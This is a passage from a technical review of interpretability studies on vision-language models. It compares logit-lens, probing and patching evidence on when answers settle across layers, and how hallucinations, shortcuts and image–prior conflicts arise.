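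A probe trained on the hidden states doesn't need the answer and did much better, with an AUROC of 0.96 for LLaVA, 0.74 for PaliGemma and 0.97 for Qwen2-VL. The sharpness of the model's attention to the image predicted almost nothing. In one case, PaliGemma attended closely to a dog but still answered that it wasn't wearing a collar. The logit lens showed "Yes" rising through layer 10 and the wrong answer overtaking it by layer 14.

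The layer numbers for LLaVA need some caution. In the main text, the correct token emerges around layer 21, and right and wrong answers are furthest apart at layer 24. But an appendix describes attention as suppressing the correct token in layers 21 to 28. Both could be true if the correct token's lead shrinks on average while right and wrong answers move apart, but the study doesn't reconcile them.

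### Several spellings of one answer

Mann and colleagues' formula computes the right answer's lead by subtracting the score of the strongest other token, even if that token is another spelling of the same answer. If "Yes" and "yes" tie for first place, the lead is zero even when every other answer scores far lower. Combining the spellings before computing the lead avoids this.

Veikherman and colleagues take the best rank among four spellings of each word and compare it with the rank of each rival spelling separately. If ranks were random, the best of four would beat a given rival 80% of the time, so a raw score of 0.8 is no better than chance. Their classifier can learn to allow for this, but a plot of the raw scores would need a line at the chance level.

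Image tokens may also decode to words in languages other than English. Feucht and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL often gives Chinese words. In a picture with a mobile phone and a landline, "phone" picked out both, while the Chinese word for a mobile phone picked out only the mobile. An English word list can therefore miss an object that the model has encoded precisely.

Restricting a study to single-token words simplifies it but changes the sample. Feucht and colleagues could keep only 56 of 80 object categories for the Qwen3 models. The names they kept are probably more common than those they dropped, and word frequency affects settling depth.

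### A default towards yes or no

Yes/no questions avoid most spelling problems, but a model's default answer can look like visual evidence. For example, in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues added strong noise to the image information in five models, restored one attention or MLP block at a time, and measured how much this helped the correct answer. They assigned blocks that helped more on correctly answered questions to a "grounding pathway", and blocks that had a larger effect during hallucinations to a "hallucination pathway".

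With the grounding pathway switched off, four of the five models answered "no" to every question. That answer is correct when the question is about an absent object, even though the model hasn't used the image. An early "no" in the trajectory may likewise be a default answer that doesn't depend on the image.

The same problem affects the study's main intervention. Weakening the hallucination pathway reduced false "yes" answers by 40 to 76%, while accuracy fell by at most two points. In Llama-3.2-Vision, false "yes" answers fell from 18.4% to 4.4% of the questions about absent objects, and overall accuracy fell from 84.8% to 84.6%. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, this implies that correct "yes" answers fell from about 88% to 74% of the questions about present objects. For InternVL3-8B, the same calculation gives a fall from 92% to 78%. In these two models, the intervention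 mainly made "no" more likely and did not make the model better at telling whether the object was there.

To remove a default from a trajectory, the experimenter can centre the readings. Let $m_\ell$ be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" at layer $\ell$. The centred value subtracts the midpoint between the averages for images with and without the object:

$$\tilde m_\ell = m_\ell - \tfrac12\big(\bar m_\ell^{\,\text{present}} + \bar m_\ell^{\,\text{absent}}\big)$$

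Suppose $m_\ell$ averages −2 when there is a dog and −4 when there isn't. The raw reading is "no" in both cases, but the centred averages are +1 and −1, so the layer distinguishes the images. The averages used for centring should come from questions separate from those being evaluated. As with calibrated accuracy, the centred value doesn't give the answer the model would produce if it stopped at that layer, so the raw value is worth reporting too.

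### Models with cross-attention

Liu and colleagues used the logit lens to check their pathways in five models. In Qwen3-VL, the grounding layers each added an average of 1.62 logits to the correct answer's lead when the model was right and subtracted 0.79 when it hallucinated, while the hallucination layers did the reverse. Llama-3.2-Vision was the only one of the five models that didn't fit this pattern. When it hallucinated, both groups of layers raised the lead by similar amounts, 0.23 and 0.29.

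This is only weak evidence that the lens fails on cross-attention models. On correctly answered questions, the two groups of layers in Llama did differ significantly, about as much as in LLaVA. The check used 200 questions per model, and Llama hallucinated on roughly 16%, so the negative result comes from a few dozen answers at most. Vankadaru and DuTell's readings of the same model also suggest that the lens works on it, so the answer position is still usable even though there are no image tokens to decode.

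### Setup checklist

1. Confirm that the image comes before the question and that image tokens can't attend to later text.
2. Measure settling depth at the answer position, and use image tokens only to find out what the model has encoded.
3. At image tokens, rank the candidate answers against each other over the object's whole region. The top word at a single patch is unreliable.
4. List all spellings of each answer, including other languages the model is likely to use, and work out the score that random ranks would give.
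5. Balance the questions between "yes" and "no", and report raw and centred readings.
6. Choose the layers separately for each model, using questions that are not part of the experiment.
7. Inspect a sample of the model's errors by hand to make sure that the answer key is right.

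## Opposing findings on what early settling means

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from answers that settle early. Some take early settling as a sign that the answer is grounded in the image, because clear visual evidence lets the model narrow down its answer in fewer layers. Others take it as a warning that the model may have used a shortcut, because using a shortcut takes fewer layers than using the evidence the question asks about. Experiments support both views, but they use very different models and tasks.

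### True words in captions gather probability earlier

The main evidence for the grounding view comes from Fazli and colleagues. They used three models with about 7 billion parameters each (InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT) to describe photographs from AMBER, a benchmark with human annotations of the objects in each picture. They identified the true and hallucinated object words in the captions and reran the model on the text up to each of these words. They then applied the logit lens at every layer to compute the top-K mass, the total probability at that layer of the K words that rank highest at the final layer.

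True words had a higher top-K mass than hallucinated ones in all three models, mainly in layers 20 to 30, which is roughly the upper third of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers. Fazli and colleagues call this difference a commitment-depth gap. They report that it holds for K from 20 to 80, but the appendix they cite for this describes a different experiment.

### Context embedding injection

They then built a method for reducing hallucinations. Its starting point is the context embedding $c$, the final-layer state at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of the caption. In InstructBLIP, this vector points more towards the output rows of true words than towards those of hallucinated words. Context embedding injection mixes it into the state at layer 10 for every new word:

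$$\tilde h_t = (1-\alpha)\,h_t + \alpha\,c$$

In the simple version, the weight $\alpha$ is fixed. The adaptive version computes a weight for each word from its top-K mass averaged over the layers, $\bar M_K$:

$$\alpha_t = \max\left\{0,\ \alpha_{\max}\cos\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\bar M_K}{\beta}\right)\right\}$$

The injection gets stronger as the average mass falls, and it stops at $\bar M_K = \beta$. (The paper prints "min" instead of "max", but with "min" the weight could never be positive.) With the InstructBLIP settings, $\alpha_{\max} = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.7$, an average mass of 0.11 gives a weight of 0.39, close to the 0.38 in the paper's example.

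Each cell below gives the results without injection, with a fixed weight, and with an adaptive weight. The first column of results comes from 500 photographs in the COCO collection, and the other two come from AMBER.

| Model | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of objects mentioned | Share of the picture's objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 55.6 / 32.4 / 32.2% | 12.8 / 6.1 / 5.6% | 52.7 / 53.4 / 51.9% |
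| LLaVA-1.5 | 55.2 / 35.2 / 34.0% | 11.3 / 6.4 / 5.9% | 50.4 / 48.6 / 48.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 33.0 / 26.0 / 26.4% | 9.3 / 10.0 / 8.6% | 60.6 / 57.8 / 60.4% |

The method clearly reduces hallucinations in the two older models, and the captions still mention nearly as many of the objects in the picture. But this only weakly supports the commitment-depth gap, because most of the benefit comes from the context embedding. The fixed version doesn't use settling depth, and its weight is based on the average weight in the adaptive version, so comparing the two shows how much the depth signal adds. On the COCO photographs they differ by at most 1.2 points, or six captions out of 500. On AMBER the adaptive version produces fewer hallucinations in all three models, but by only 0.5 to 1.4 points.

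The paper's example also raises doubts about what the signal detects. The word with the average mass of 0.11 is "There" at the start of a sentence, and the injection changes it to "The". "There" is neither true nor false, and its mass may be low just because many words can begin a sentence.

### Does the gap measure grounding?

The gap in top-K mass between true and hallucinated words is probably real, but it doesn't establish that true words settle earlier. Top-K mass depends on the model's final confidence as well as on how early a word settles. Unless each curve is divided by its value at the last layer, hallucinated words could have lower curves just because the model is less sure of them.

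The mass also does not show when the chosen word became the most probable. Suppose a model describing a desk writes "books" when there are none on it. The top 40 words probably include "laptop" and "cup", which name objects that are on the desk, so a low mass in the middle layers does not show that "books" became the most probable word late.

The choice of lens is a smaller worry. Gupta and colleagues warn that the logit lens's top words in early layers are hard to trust, but this gap is mainly in later layers. The paper's formula omits the final normalisation, probably as shorthand, since the formula for the model's own output omits it too. If the code also omits it, each curve rises partly because the state vector's length grows, which makes the logits larger and concentrates the probability on fewer words.

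A more serious problem is that Fazli and colleagues did not match true and hallucinated words for frequency or position in the caption. Position probably matters most, since they note that hallucinations often occur late in a caption. By then the model has usually named the obvious objects, and many nouns could follow a phrase like "in addition, there are several". Captions also tend to mention true objects more than once, and repeated words can settle early. Frequency could bias the comparison in either direction, because models often hallucinate common things such as cars, books and people.

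Finally, a true word may not be grounded in the picture. AMBER records whether an object is in the picture, but not whether the model used the picture to name it. A model that has recognised a bathroom can write "sink" without detecting one, and it will usually be right. Fazli and colleagues would count that "sink" as true, and it could settle early because of the language prior. Their result is therefore also compatible with the shortcut view.

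### Evidence from middle layers

Removing the image tests more directly whether a prediction depends on it. *Extracting Visual Facts from Intermediate Layers for Mitigating Hallucinations* (2025) decodes every layer twice, once with the image and once with only the text, and measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions. In its examples, correct words are more probable at layers where the image changes the prediction more. This fits the grounding view, although a few examples can't show how general the pattern is.

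Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs*, give an example with a black apple. With the logit lens, "black" leads from about layer 17 until the final two layers, where "red" overtakes it. The wrong answer settles very late, as the grounding view predicts. But they found that such late changes are also common in correct outputs, so a late change alone does not identify a hallucination.

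They also decoded the separate outputs of attention and the MLP in each layer. "Red" never ranked first in either, but it kept appearing among the lower-ranked words, and its total score was the highest. This is possible because the residual stream adds the outputs. If attention adds 3 to "black" and 2 to "red", and an MLP adds 3 to "apple" and 2 to "red", then "red" has the highest total, 4. Lyu and colleagues use this pattern to correct captions. They replace any generated word that never ranked first in either kind of output with the word that did so most often, and they report fewer hallucinations. They interpret attention as visual perception and the MLPs as stored knowledge, but this oversimplifies, because attention also brings in information from the text.

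Image classifiers can lose a correct answer in their later layers too. Baldock and colleagues selected 100 pictures that had a large prediction depth when the network had not seen them in training, but a small one when it had. A nearest-neighbour vote at layer 4 classified 98% of them correctly, compared with 25% for the full network. The selection exaggerates the effect, because pictures with a small depth in training tend to resemble their true class in the early layers.

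### Shortcuts that are easier than the evidence

The shortcut view has its best support in image classifiers. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, study spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not in the test data. They argue that networks learn easy features first and in their early layers. A spurious feature should therefore do harm only when it is easier than the real one, and it should then lower the prediction depth. They call a feature $s$ harmful to a model $\mathcal M$ if

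$$\Psi_{\mathcal M}(X, y) < \Psi_{\mathcal M}(X, y \mid \mathrm{do}(s))$$

$\Psi$ is the difficulty of predicting the label $y$ from the input $X$, and $\mathrm{do}(s)$ means breaking the link between the feature and the label. So a feature is harmful if the task becomes harder once the feature stops being useful. Whether a feature is harmful depends on the model. For example, if the position of a white patch reveals whether a digit is even or odd, a network that ignores position can't use the patch.

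To test the argument, they stacked two small pictures on top of each other. During training, both halves matched the label perfectly, so a 0 might always appear above a coat and a 1 above a dress. The top half counted as the spurious feature. They then blanked it out and measured how well a ResNet-18 classifier did with the bottom half alone. The figures in brackets are the mean prediction depths for each kind of picture:

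| Spurious top half | Real bottom half | Accuracy with the top half blank |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Clothes (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothes (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.8% |

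With two classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy. The network did not use the spurious half when it was harder and relied on it completely when it was easier by 1.7 layers or more. The accuracies near 99% show that a blank top half alone does not cause many errors.

In the last row, the depths differ by only 1.1 layers, and the result varied across the four training runs with a standard deviation of 20 points. Murali and colleagues explain that when the two features are about equally easy, the random starting weights determine which one the network learns. Two runs at 50% and two at about 88% would give roughly the reported average and spread. Prediction depth indicates which feature the network will learn only when the two features differ enough in depth.

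Backgrounds had a similar effect in ordinary photographs. Murali and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of cows, mostly on grass, and birds, mostly on water. Many pictures had a prediction depth of 1, and accuracy was only 59.9% on test pictures with the backgrounds swapped. Training on a balanced set raised test accuracy to 80.2% and moved the prediction depths towards later layers. This is good evidence that removing a shortcut can delay settling.

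The medical results are more realistic but harder to interpret. In one set of chest X-rays, most pneumonia images came from one collection and most healthy images from another. Prediction depths were concentrated in the first four layers of a 121-layer network, and heat maps showed that these layers used areas outside the lungs. In another set, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was the chest drain used to treat it. The mean prediction depth was 53 when all the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75 when none did. The network also separated sick from healthy patients better when the sick ones had drains (AUROC 0.94 against 0.74). Patients with drains may differ in other visible ways, so the drain may not explain the whole difference.

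Murali and colleagues propose monitoring prediction depth during training to detect shortcuts. In the X-ray data, the early peaks appeared within the first two passes through the training set, while accuracy showed no sign of a problem. But interpreting a low depth requires knowing how hard the task should be. Plain handwritten digits have a mean depth of 2.2 without any added shortcut because they are easy. An early peak is suspicious for a collapsed lung because radiologists find the condition hard to detect. So although the argument shows that harmful shortcuts should lower the depth, a low depth alone doesn't indicate a shortcut.

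### Early errors in an audio model

Wrong answers can also appear early in a model that processes sound. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the 48-layer model Qwen3-Omni multiple-choice questions about sound clips. They asked each question twice, once with the clip and once with only the model's own written caption of the clip. For example, the model answered "lion" when given a roar, but "wolf" when given its caption of the roar.

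Fan and colleagues selected 73 clips for which the model answered correctly from the sound but wrongly from the caption. In the caption runs, the wrong answer first took over at a median depth of 12%, or about layer 6. It did so within the first 20% of the layers for 43 of the clips, and before the output layer for 62. They conclude that the model usually settles on a wrong answer early and never revises it.

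The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. Fan and colleagues call the logit lens noisy in early layers and limit their general claims to the middle ones, yet most of these takeovers happen early. A first takeover can also easily happen by chance. If a takeover means that an option outranks the other three, and the readings are random and independent at each layer, the eventual answer would lead at least once in the first three layers in 58% of runs ($1 - 0.75^3$). The options are also printed in the prompt, so a lens that reads those positions could pick up the word "wolf" from the input. Checking how often the wrong answer kept the lead would be a better test of commitment.

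Correct answers also start to emerge at about the same depth. Fan and colleagues compared real sound with silence and found that, starting at about 12% depth, the model's readings favoured the right option significantly more often with the sound. Early emergence in this model therefore does not distinguish an answer based on the sound from an error based on the caption.

The result also depends on the token position where the lens is applied. On a clip about the Kennedy assassination, words for the event were readable at the audio positions from about 8% of the way through the layers, but "Dallas" became the top prediction at the answer position only in the last layers.

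The caption runs aren't a clear example of a shortcut either, because the decisive sound was missing from the input. The study shows that an answer based on incomplete evidence can appear early, but the model might not have preferred the caption if it had also had the sound.

### Shortcuts have no single layer

Researchers could look for shortcuts in early layers if shortcuts always acted there. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether a shortcut can be traced to particular layers of an image classifier. They divided each network into six blocks and trained one copy on clean data and another on data with a shortcut. They also trained hybrids in which some blocks learned from the clean data and the rest from the data with the shortcut. All the networks started with the same weights and saw the same images in the same order, apart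 from the shortcut.

Let $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{short}}$ be the error rates of the two ordinary networks on clean test pictures. For the first $i$ blocks, Tsoy and Konstantinov define

$$\mathrm{encoding}_i = e_{\text{short}} - e(\text{first } i \text{ clean, rest shortcut})$$

$$\mathrm{forgetting}_i = e(\text{first } i \text{ shortcut, rest clean}) - e_{\text{clean}}$$

Encoding measures how much of the error disappears when the first blocks never learn from the shortcut. Forgetting measures how much error remains when the first blocks have learned from it but the later ones have not. Dividing by $e_{\text{short}} - e_{\text{clean}}$ turns both into percentages, and the increase from one value of $i$ to the next shows how much each block adds.

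These results are for DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer. In one task, the shortcut was a handwritten digit in the corner of the picture. In the other, the network had to recognise blond hair and could use the person's gender as a shortcut.

| Block | Encoding, digit | Encoding, gender | Forgetting, digit | Forgetting, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 40.3% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
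| 3 | 39.5% | 8.7% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 18.5% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 58.9% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 7.2% | 80.6% | 84.7% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcut learning is spread over the whole network, with earlier layers encoding the spurious feature and later layers forgetting the real one. This order is consistent, but the encoding can still happen quite late. The network encodes the spurious feature mainly in blocks 2 and 3 when it is a digit, but mainly in block 5 when it is gender. Across their experiments, the dataset and the architecture together explain more than 80% of the variation in where encoding happens. When they changed one block at a time, no single block accounted for the whole effect in any of the four architectures.

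"Forgetting" is a rather strong word for what happens in block 6, a single linear layer that turns the finished features into class scores. In the digit task, the shortcut raised the error from 3.4% to 17.5%. Training only the last layer on clean data removed about 81% of that increase, even though all the other blocks had learned from the shortcut. So most of the information about the real object must still have been available, but the last layer gave it too little weight.

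Sound classifiers also show shortcuts at several depths. *SpurAudio* (2026) compares the accuracy of classifiers that learn from a few examples per class when background sounds are familiar and when they are changed. In ResNet12 with five examples per class, changing the background already lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points when the classifier used features from the network's first stage, and by about 10 points when it used features from the final stage.

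In a language model, a shortcut can act mainly in the last layers. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews. They inserted certain actors' names into about 0.3% of the training reviews, always with the same label for each actor. When the label paired with an actor contradicted the tone of a test review, accuracy fell by 33 points on average.

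Eshuijs and colleagues used a form of patching to trace the cause. The first MLP adds information about the actor at the position of the name, and a few attention heads in the last two of the 12 layers use it to change the label. Restoring this path alone reproduced 57 to 69% of the effect. They call the decision premature because these heads respond to the name before the model has processed the whole review. But the heads are in the last two layers, so a logit lens at the answer position would probably show the name's direct effect only there, and this shortcut would make the answer settle late.

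### How the findings fit together

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compare different things. Fazli and colleagues compare true and false words in a trained model's captions. Murali and colleagues compare training sets with and without an easy cue, and use nearest neighbours to read the layers. The errors in the audio model come from runs without the decisive sound. Tsoy and Konstantinov measure which layers' training causes the errors, not the layer at which an answer settles.

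Ease of processing can explain most of the remaining conflict. A large dog in the middle of a photograph is easy to recognise, and so is a white patch that always appears with the same label. Both should lead to early, confident answers. Baldock and colleagues found that pictures with a smaller prediction depth had a larger gap between the top two logits (the correlation between depth and gap was −0.70). Early settling was therefore a sign of an easy decision, and such decisions were usually correct because most easy pictures belonged to the class they resembled.

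The meaning of an early answer can thus reverse when the mix of questions changes. Suppose 60% of answers based on clear evidence settle early, as do 60% of those based on strong shortcuts and 20% of all others. The table shows two invented sets of 100 answers:

| Basis of the answer | Set A: all | Set A: early | Set B: all | Set B: early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence | 50 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
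| Strong shortcut | 10 | 6 | 60 | 36 |
| Neither | 40 | 8 | 30 | 6 |

In set A, 30 of the 44 early answers (68%) rest on clear evidence, while in set B, 36 of the 48 (75%) rest on shortcuts. A rule that trusts early answers would therefore work fairly well on set A and fail badly on set B, even though each kind of answer is equally likely to settle early in both sets.

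## When the image contradicts the prior

Conflict items avoid some of this ambiguity. If a banana in a photo has been recoloured blue, the answer based on the image is "blue" and the answer based on the prior is "yellow", so an experimenter can track the difference between the two words' scores through the layers. Conflict items give the sharpest evidence of any kind of item, although models may process odd pictures somewhat differently from ordinary ones.

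Three studies from 2026 used the logit lens, trained probes and patching to find where the image overrides the prior. They report different depths, mostly because they measured different things.

### The layer where "blue" overtakes "yellow"

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used Visual CounterFact, a dataset of edited pictures of 493 objects in unusual colours and 727 scenes that reverse the usual size relation between two objects. They applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt and took the highest logit among up to six spellings of each answer. In BLIP-2, using six spellings instead of one improved the average rank of the answer shown in the image from 170 to 2.8.

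They define the crossover as the first layer where the image's answer overtakes the prior's and still leads one layer later. With $m_\ell$ for the margin at layer $\ell$, this is roughly

$$\ell_{\text{cross}} = \min\{\ell : m_\ell > 0 \text{ and } m_{\ell+1} > 0\}$$

In the eight-layer banana example, this rule gives layer 6, because the lead at layer 4 doesn't last. But the rule checks only the next layer, so the prior's answer can still win at the last layer. The win rate in the table is the share of items on which the image's answer is ahead at the last layer.

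| Model | Crossover, colour | Win rate, colour | Crossover, size | Win rate, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 91% | 49% | 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40% | 82% | 47% | 64% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 91% | 53% | 75% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 96% | 61% | 92% |
| BLIP-2 | 62% | 92% | 70% | 58% |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 58% | 55% | 76% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 75% | 64% | 85% |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 87% | 54% | 74% |
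| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 91% | 45% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 96% | not given | not given |

Crossover depth did not predict reliability, as LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2-8B show on colour. Across the seven smaller models, the rank correlation between depth and win rate is about −0.36 for colour and +0.21 for size. With so few models, neither correlation can be distinguished from zero.

On colour, the larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL crossed earlier and won more often. LLaVA-1.5 was the exception, as its 13B model crossed later than its 7B model and had the same win rate. On size, the larger InternVL2 did no better than the smaller one. The size results are doubtful, though, because agreement fell to 48–54%, about chance, when the researchers asked which object is smaller instead of which is bigger. The models may have been matching keywords.

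The win rates also differ from what the models wrote. In InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-NeXT, the image's colour ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary at the last layer. These models were probably about to begin with a word like "The", so the margin was measured before the position where they would write the colour. The patching results, which cover 100 colour items per model, imply that InternVL2-8B wrote the image's colour about 80 times and LLaVA-OneVision about 77 times. The large gap between these two models' win rates therefore seems to come from the measurement.

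The conclusion about depth still holds despite this problem. On 293 colour items, LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL2-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B gave the image's colour in 86.0%, 83.6% and 88.4% of their answers, although their crossovers range from 42% to 71%. The benefit of scale looks much smaller in written answers, where the implied rates for the two InternVL2 models are 80% and 84%.

### Failures that encode the right colour

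A model could answer "yellow" because it never encoded the blue, or because it encoded it but didn't use it. To find out which, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran each model on the recoloured picture and on the normal one, and measured the distance between the hidden states at the layer three-quarters of the way to the crossover. A larger distance means the model distinguishes the two pictures more strongly.

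Across the ten models, the average distance in successful runs was 0.81 to 1.20 times that in failed runs. Six models showed no significant difference, and in three of the other four the distance was larger in failed runs. Linear probes were also about equally confident in successful and failed runs. *Encoded but Unused* similarly found that image tokens contain the evidence for the right answer in most errors. However, the distance reflects anything that recolouring changes, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific colour labels would be a stricter test.

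They also compared the seven smaller models with each other. The win rate had a rank correlation of 0.847 with the average final margin, but only 0.198 with the distance between hidden states. Neither figure is very informative. An item counts as a win when its final margin is positive, so models with larger average margins will almost inevitably win more often. The distances range from 3.8 in LLaVA-NeXT to 178.6 in DeepSeek-Janus, perhaps largely because the models' hidden states have different scales. The comparison of successes and failures within each model is much better evidence that the colour was usually available.

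### A true count that appears and disappears

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied 197 pairs of pictures, each with a normal picture and a version edited to show an unfamiliar count, such as an ostrich with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 138 of the normal pictures correctly but only 6 of the edited ones, and in 131 of the 138 pairs it repeated its original answer after the edit.

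They used probes instead of a lens, training a small neural network at every layer to predict a count from 1 to 9 from the state at the answer position. They trained the probes on a separate set of pictures that the model had counted correctly, then applied them to edited pictures on which the model gave the familiar count. In 49.8% of these errors in the 3B model and 62.5% in the 7B model, the true count received more than half of the probe's probability at some intermediate layer before the familiar count permanently overtook it. They considered only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out pictures.

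These percentages call for caution because a true count has to pass 50% at only one of several layers, and the probe readings fluctuate a good deal from layer to layer. It would help to know how often an equally implausible wrong count, such as four legs, passes the same test. The held-out pictures were also ordinary ones that the model had counted correctly, so accuracy on them doesn't guarantee accuracy on pictures of three-legged ostriches. Large counts were rare in training, with only 53 examples of nine.

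In every training picture, the true count matched the model's answer, so training did not determine which of the two the probe would read. It might read the count seen in the image from the middle layers and the forthcoming answer from the late ones. Its output could then switch from "three" to "two" even if the state still encoded "three".

Zhou and colleagues therefore tested whether the readable count affects the output. For each pair, they measured how far the edit moved the probe's margin between the true and the familiar count, $u_\ell$, and how far it moved the model's own final margin, $M$. They then fitted

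$$M = a + \beta_\ell\,\hat u_\ell + \varepsilon$$

where $\hat u_\ell$ is $u_\ell$ in standard deviations, $a$ is an intercept for the type of picture, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. In the 3B model, $\beta$ was 0.12 for the average over layers 12–23 and 0.88 for layers 24–35. The rise was to be expected, because the last state determines the output, but its abruptness was not.

Their patching experiment gives stronger evidence. They copied the state at the answer position from the run on the edited picture into the run on the normal one. Copying the state hardly changed the margin before layers 21–23. The average shift then jumped from 0.067 logits after layer 26 to 0.223 after layer 27, and reached 0.301 at the last layer. Copying at the last layer reproduces the edited picture's output exactly, so 0.301 is the edit's entire average effect. The state at the answer position therefore carried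 22% of the effect after layer 26 and 74% after layer 27. Nearly all of the jump came from the attention in layer 27 (the 28th of 36 layers, counting from 0).

The true count is therefore often readable from a state that does not yet control the answer. The total effect, a shift of 0.301 logits, also multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by only 1.35, which explains why the model nearly always repeated the familiar count.

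### Following the evidence to the answer position

Vankadaru and DuTell used patching to trace the evidence through eleven models. Most of their results come from WHOOPS, a collection of strange pictures, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where a model would predict a parrot. Each model had 391 to 425 valid conflicts, and the image's answer won in 64 to 82% of them.

They made a grayscale copy of each picture, which removes some of the evidence and lowers the margin. They then ran the model on the original and replaced hidden states with those from the grayscale run, either at the image positions or at the answer position, in one of eight bands of layers. If $m$ is the final margin, the share of the effect that a patch reproduces is

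$$\frac{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{gray}}}$$

At the bottom of the network, patching the image positions reproduces the full effect, while patching the answer position reproduces none of it. This largely reverses at the top, so the two curves must cross, and they did so at 53 to 74% of the depth. Llama-3.2 has no image tokens, so the researchers instead replaced the image vectors that its cross-attention layers attend to.

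A finer map of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a patch at one layer at a time, shows the handover:

| Layer | Image positions | Answer position |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 92% | 2% |
| 14 | 90% | 4% |
| 16 | 79% | 14% |
| 18 | 65% | 27% |
| 20 | 45% | 44% |
| 22 | 24% | 65% |
| 24 | 18% | 72% |
| 28 | 7% | 88% |

The crossing is at 63% of the depth in this map, but at 58% in the eight-band version because that version assigns each patch to the first layer of its band.

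The route was much the same when the image agreed with the prior. In the nine models in the main comparison, the crossing moved by at most 6% of the depth. Only six of the nine met the limit set in advance for how close the two cases had to be, and some models had few agreeing items (only 19 in LLaVA-1.5). Still, the result suggests that a model processes the image the same way in both cases, with no special circuit for conflicts, and that the prior sometimes outweighs the information from the image.

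The crossing also depends on what the patch removes. It was earlier by up to 9% of the depth with a blurred or noisy copy instead of a grayscale one, and later by 4 to 19% with a different image of the same scene. A crossing of 58% therefore applies only to a particular model and type of edit.

### When the untrained readout becomes informative

Vankadaru and DuTell also used the logit lens to read the margin at the answer position, and tested how well it predicts which answer finally wins. The table compares this readout with the patching results. The last column gives the share of image wins that became prior wins when they disabled 20 attention heads, which are discussed below.

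| Model | Crossing | AUROC at 62.5% of depth | AUROC at 75% of depth | Image wins lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 53% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 6.5% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 55% | 0.89 | 0.93 | 8.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 57% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 11.8% |
| Idefics2-8B | 57% | 0.83 | 0.90 | 4.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 10.5% |
| BakLLaVA-7B | 59% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 14.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59% | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.8% |
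| LFM2-VL-3B | 66% | 0.63 | 0.78 | 21.1% |
| Emu3-Chat | 68% | 0.74 | 0.81 | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 7.3% |
| Fuyu-8B | 74% | 0.54 | 0.72 | 11.5% |

At 62.5% of the depth, the seven models with a crossing below 60% all have an AUROC of at least 0.80, while the other four have 0.74 or less. So the lens becomes informative at roughly the depth where the evidence reaches the answer position. This is good support for using an untrained readout on conflicts, provided the layer is chosen to suit the model. In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, a readout at three-quarters of the depth is barely better than guessing.

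The readout partly reflects the prior. A prediction based only on the margin without the image had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.68. Adding the intermediate readout raised the AUROC by 0.18 to 0.26 in eight of twelve models, but did not improve it in LFM2-VL or Fuyu.

### What tips the balance

Two properties of an item affected the outcome in nearly every model. The researchers varied the clarity of the picture $\tau$ with blur and noise, measured the strength of the prior $\pi$ as the text-only margin in its favour, and fitted the probability $P$ that the image's answer wins:

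$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a\log\tau - b\,\pi + c$$

Both weights, $a$ and $b$, were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models. Clearer pictures helped about equally whether the prior was weak or strong. But together the two properties explained only 3 to 10% of the variation (measured as deviance) in held-out items, so they are weak predictors for any single picture.

Within the picture, the contradicting object mattered most. Blurring the eagle lowered the margin more than blurring the rest of the picture. When the whole picture was very blurry, restoring only the object raised the image's win rate by 10 to 35 points.

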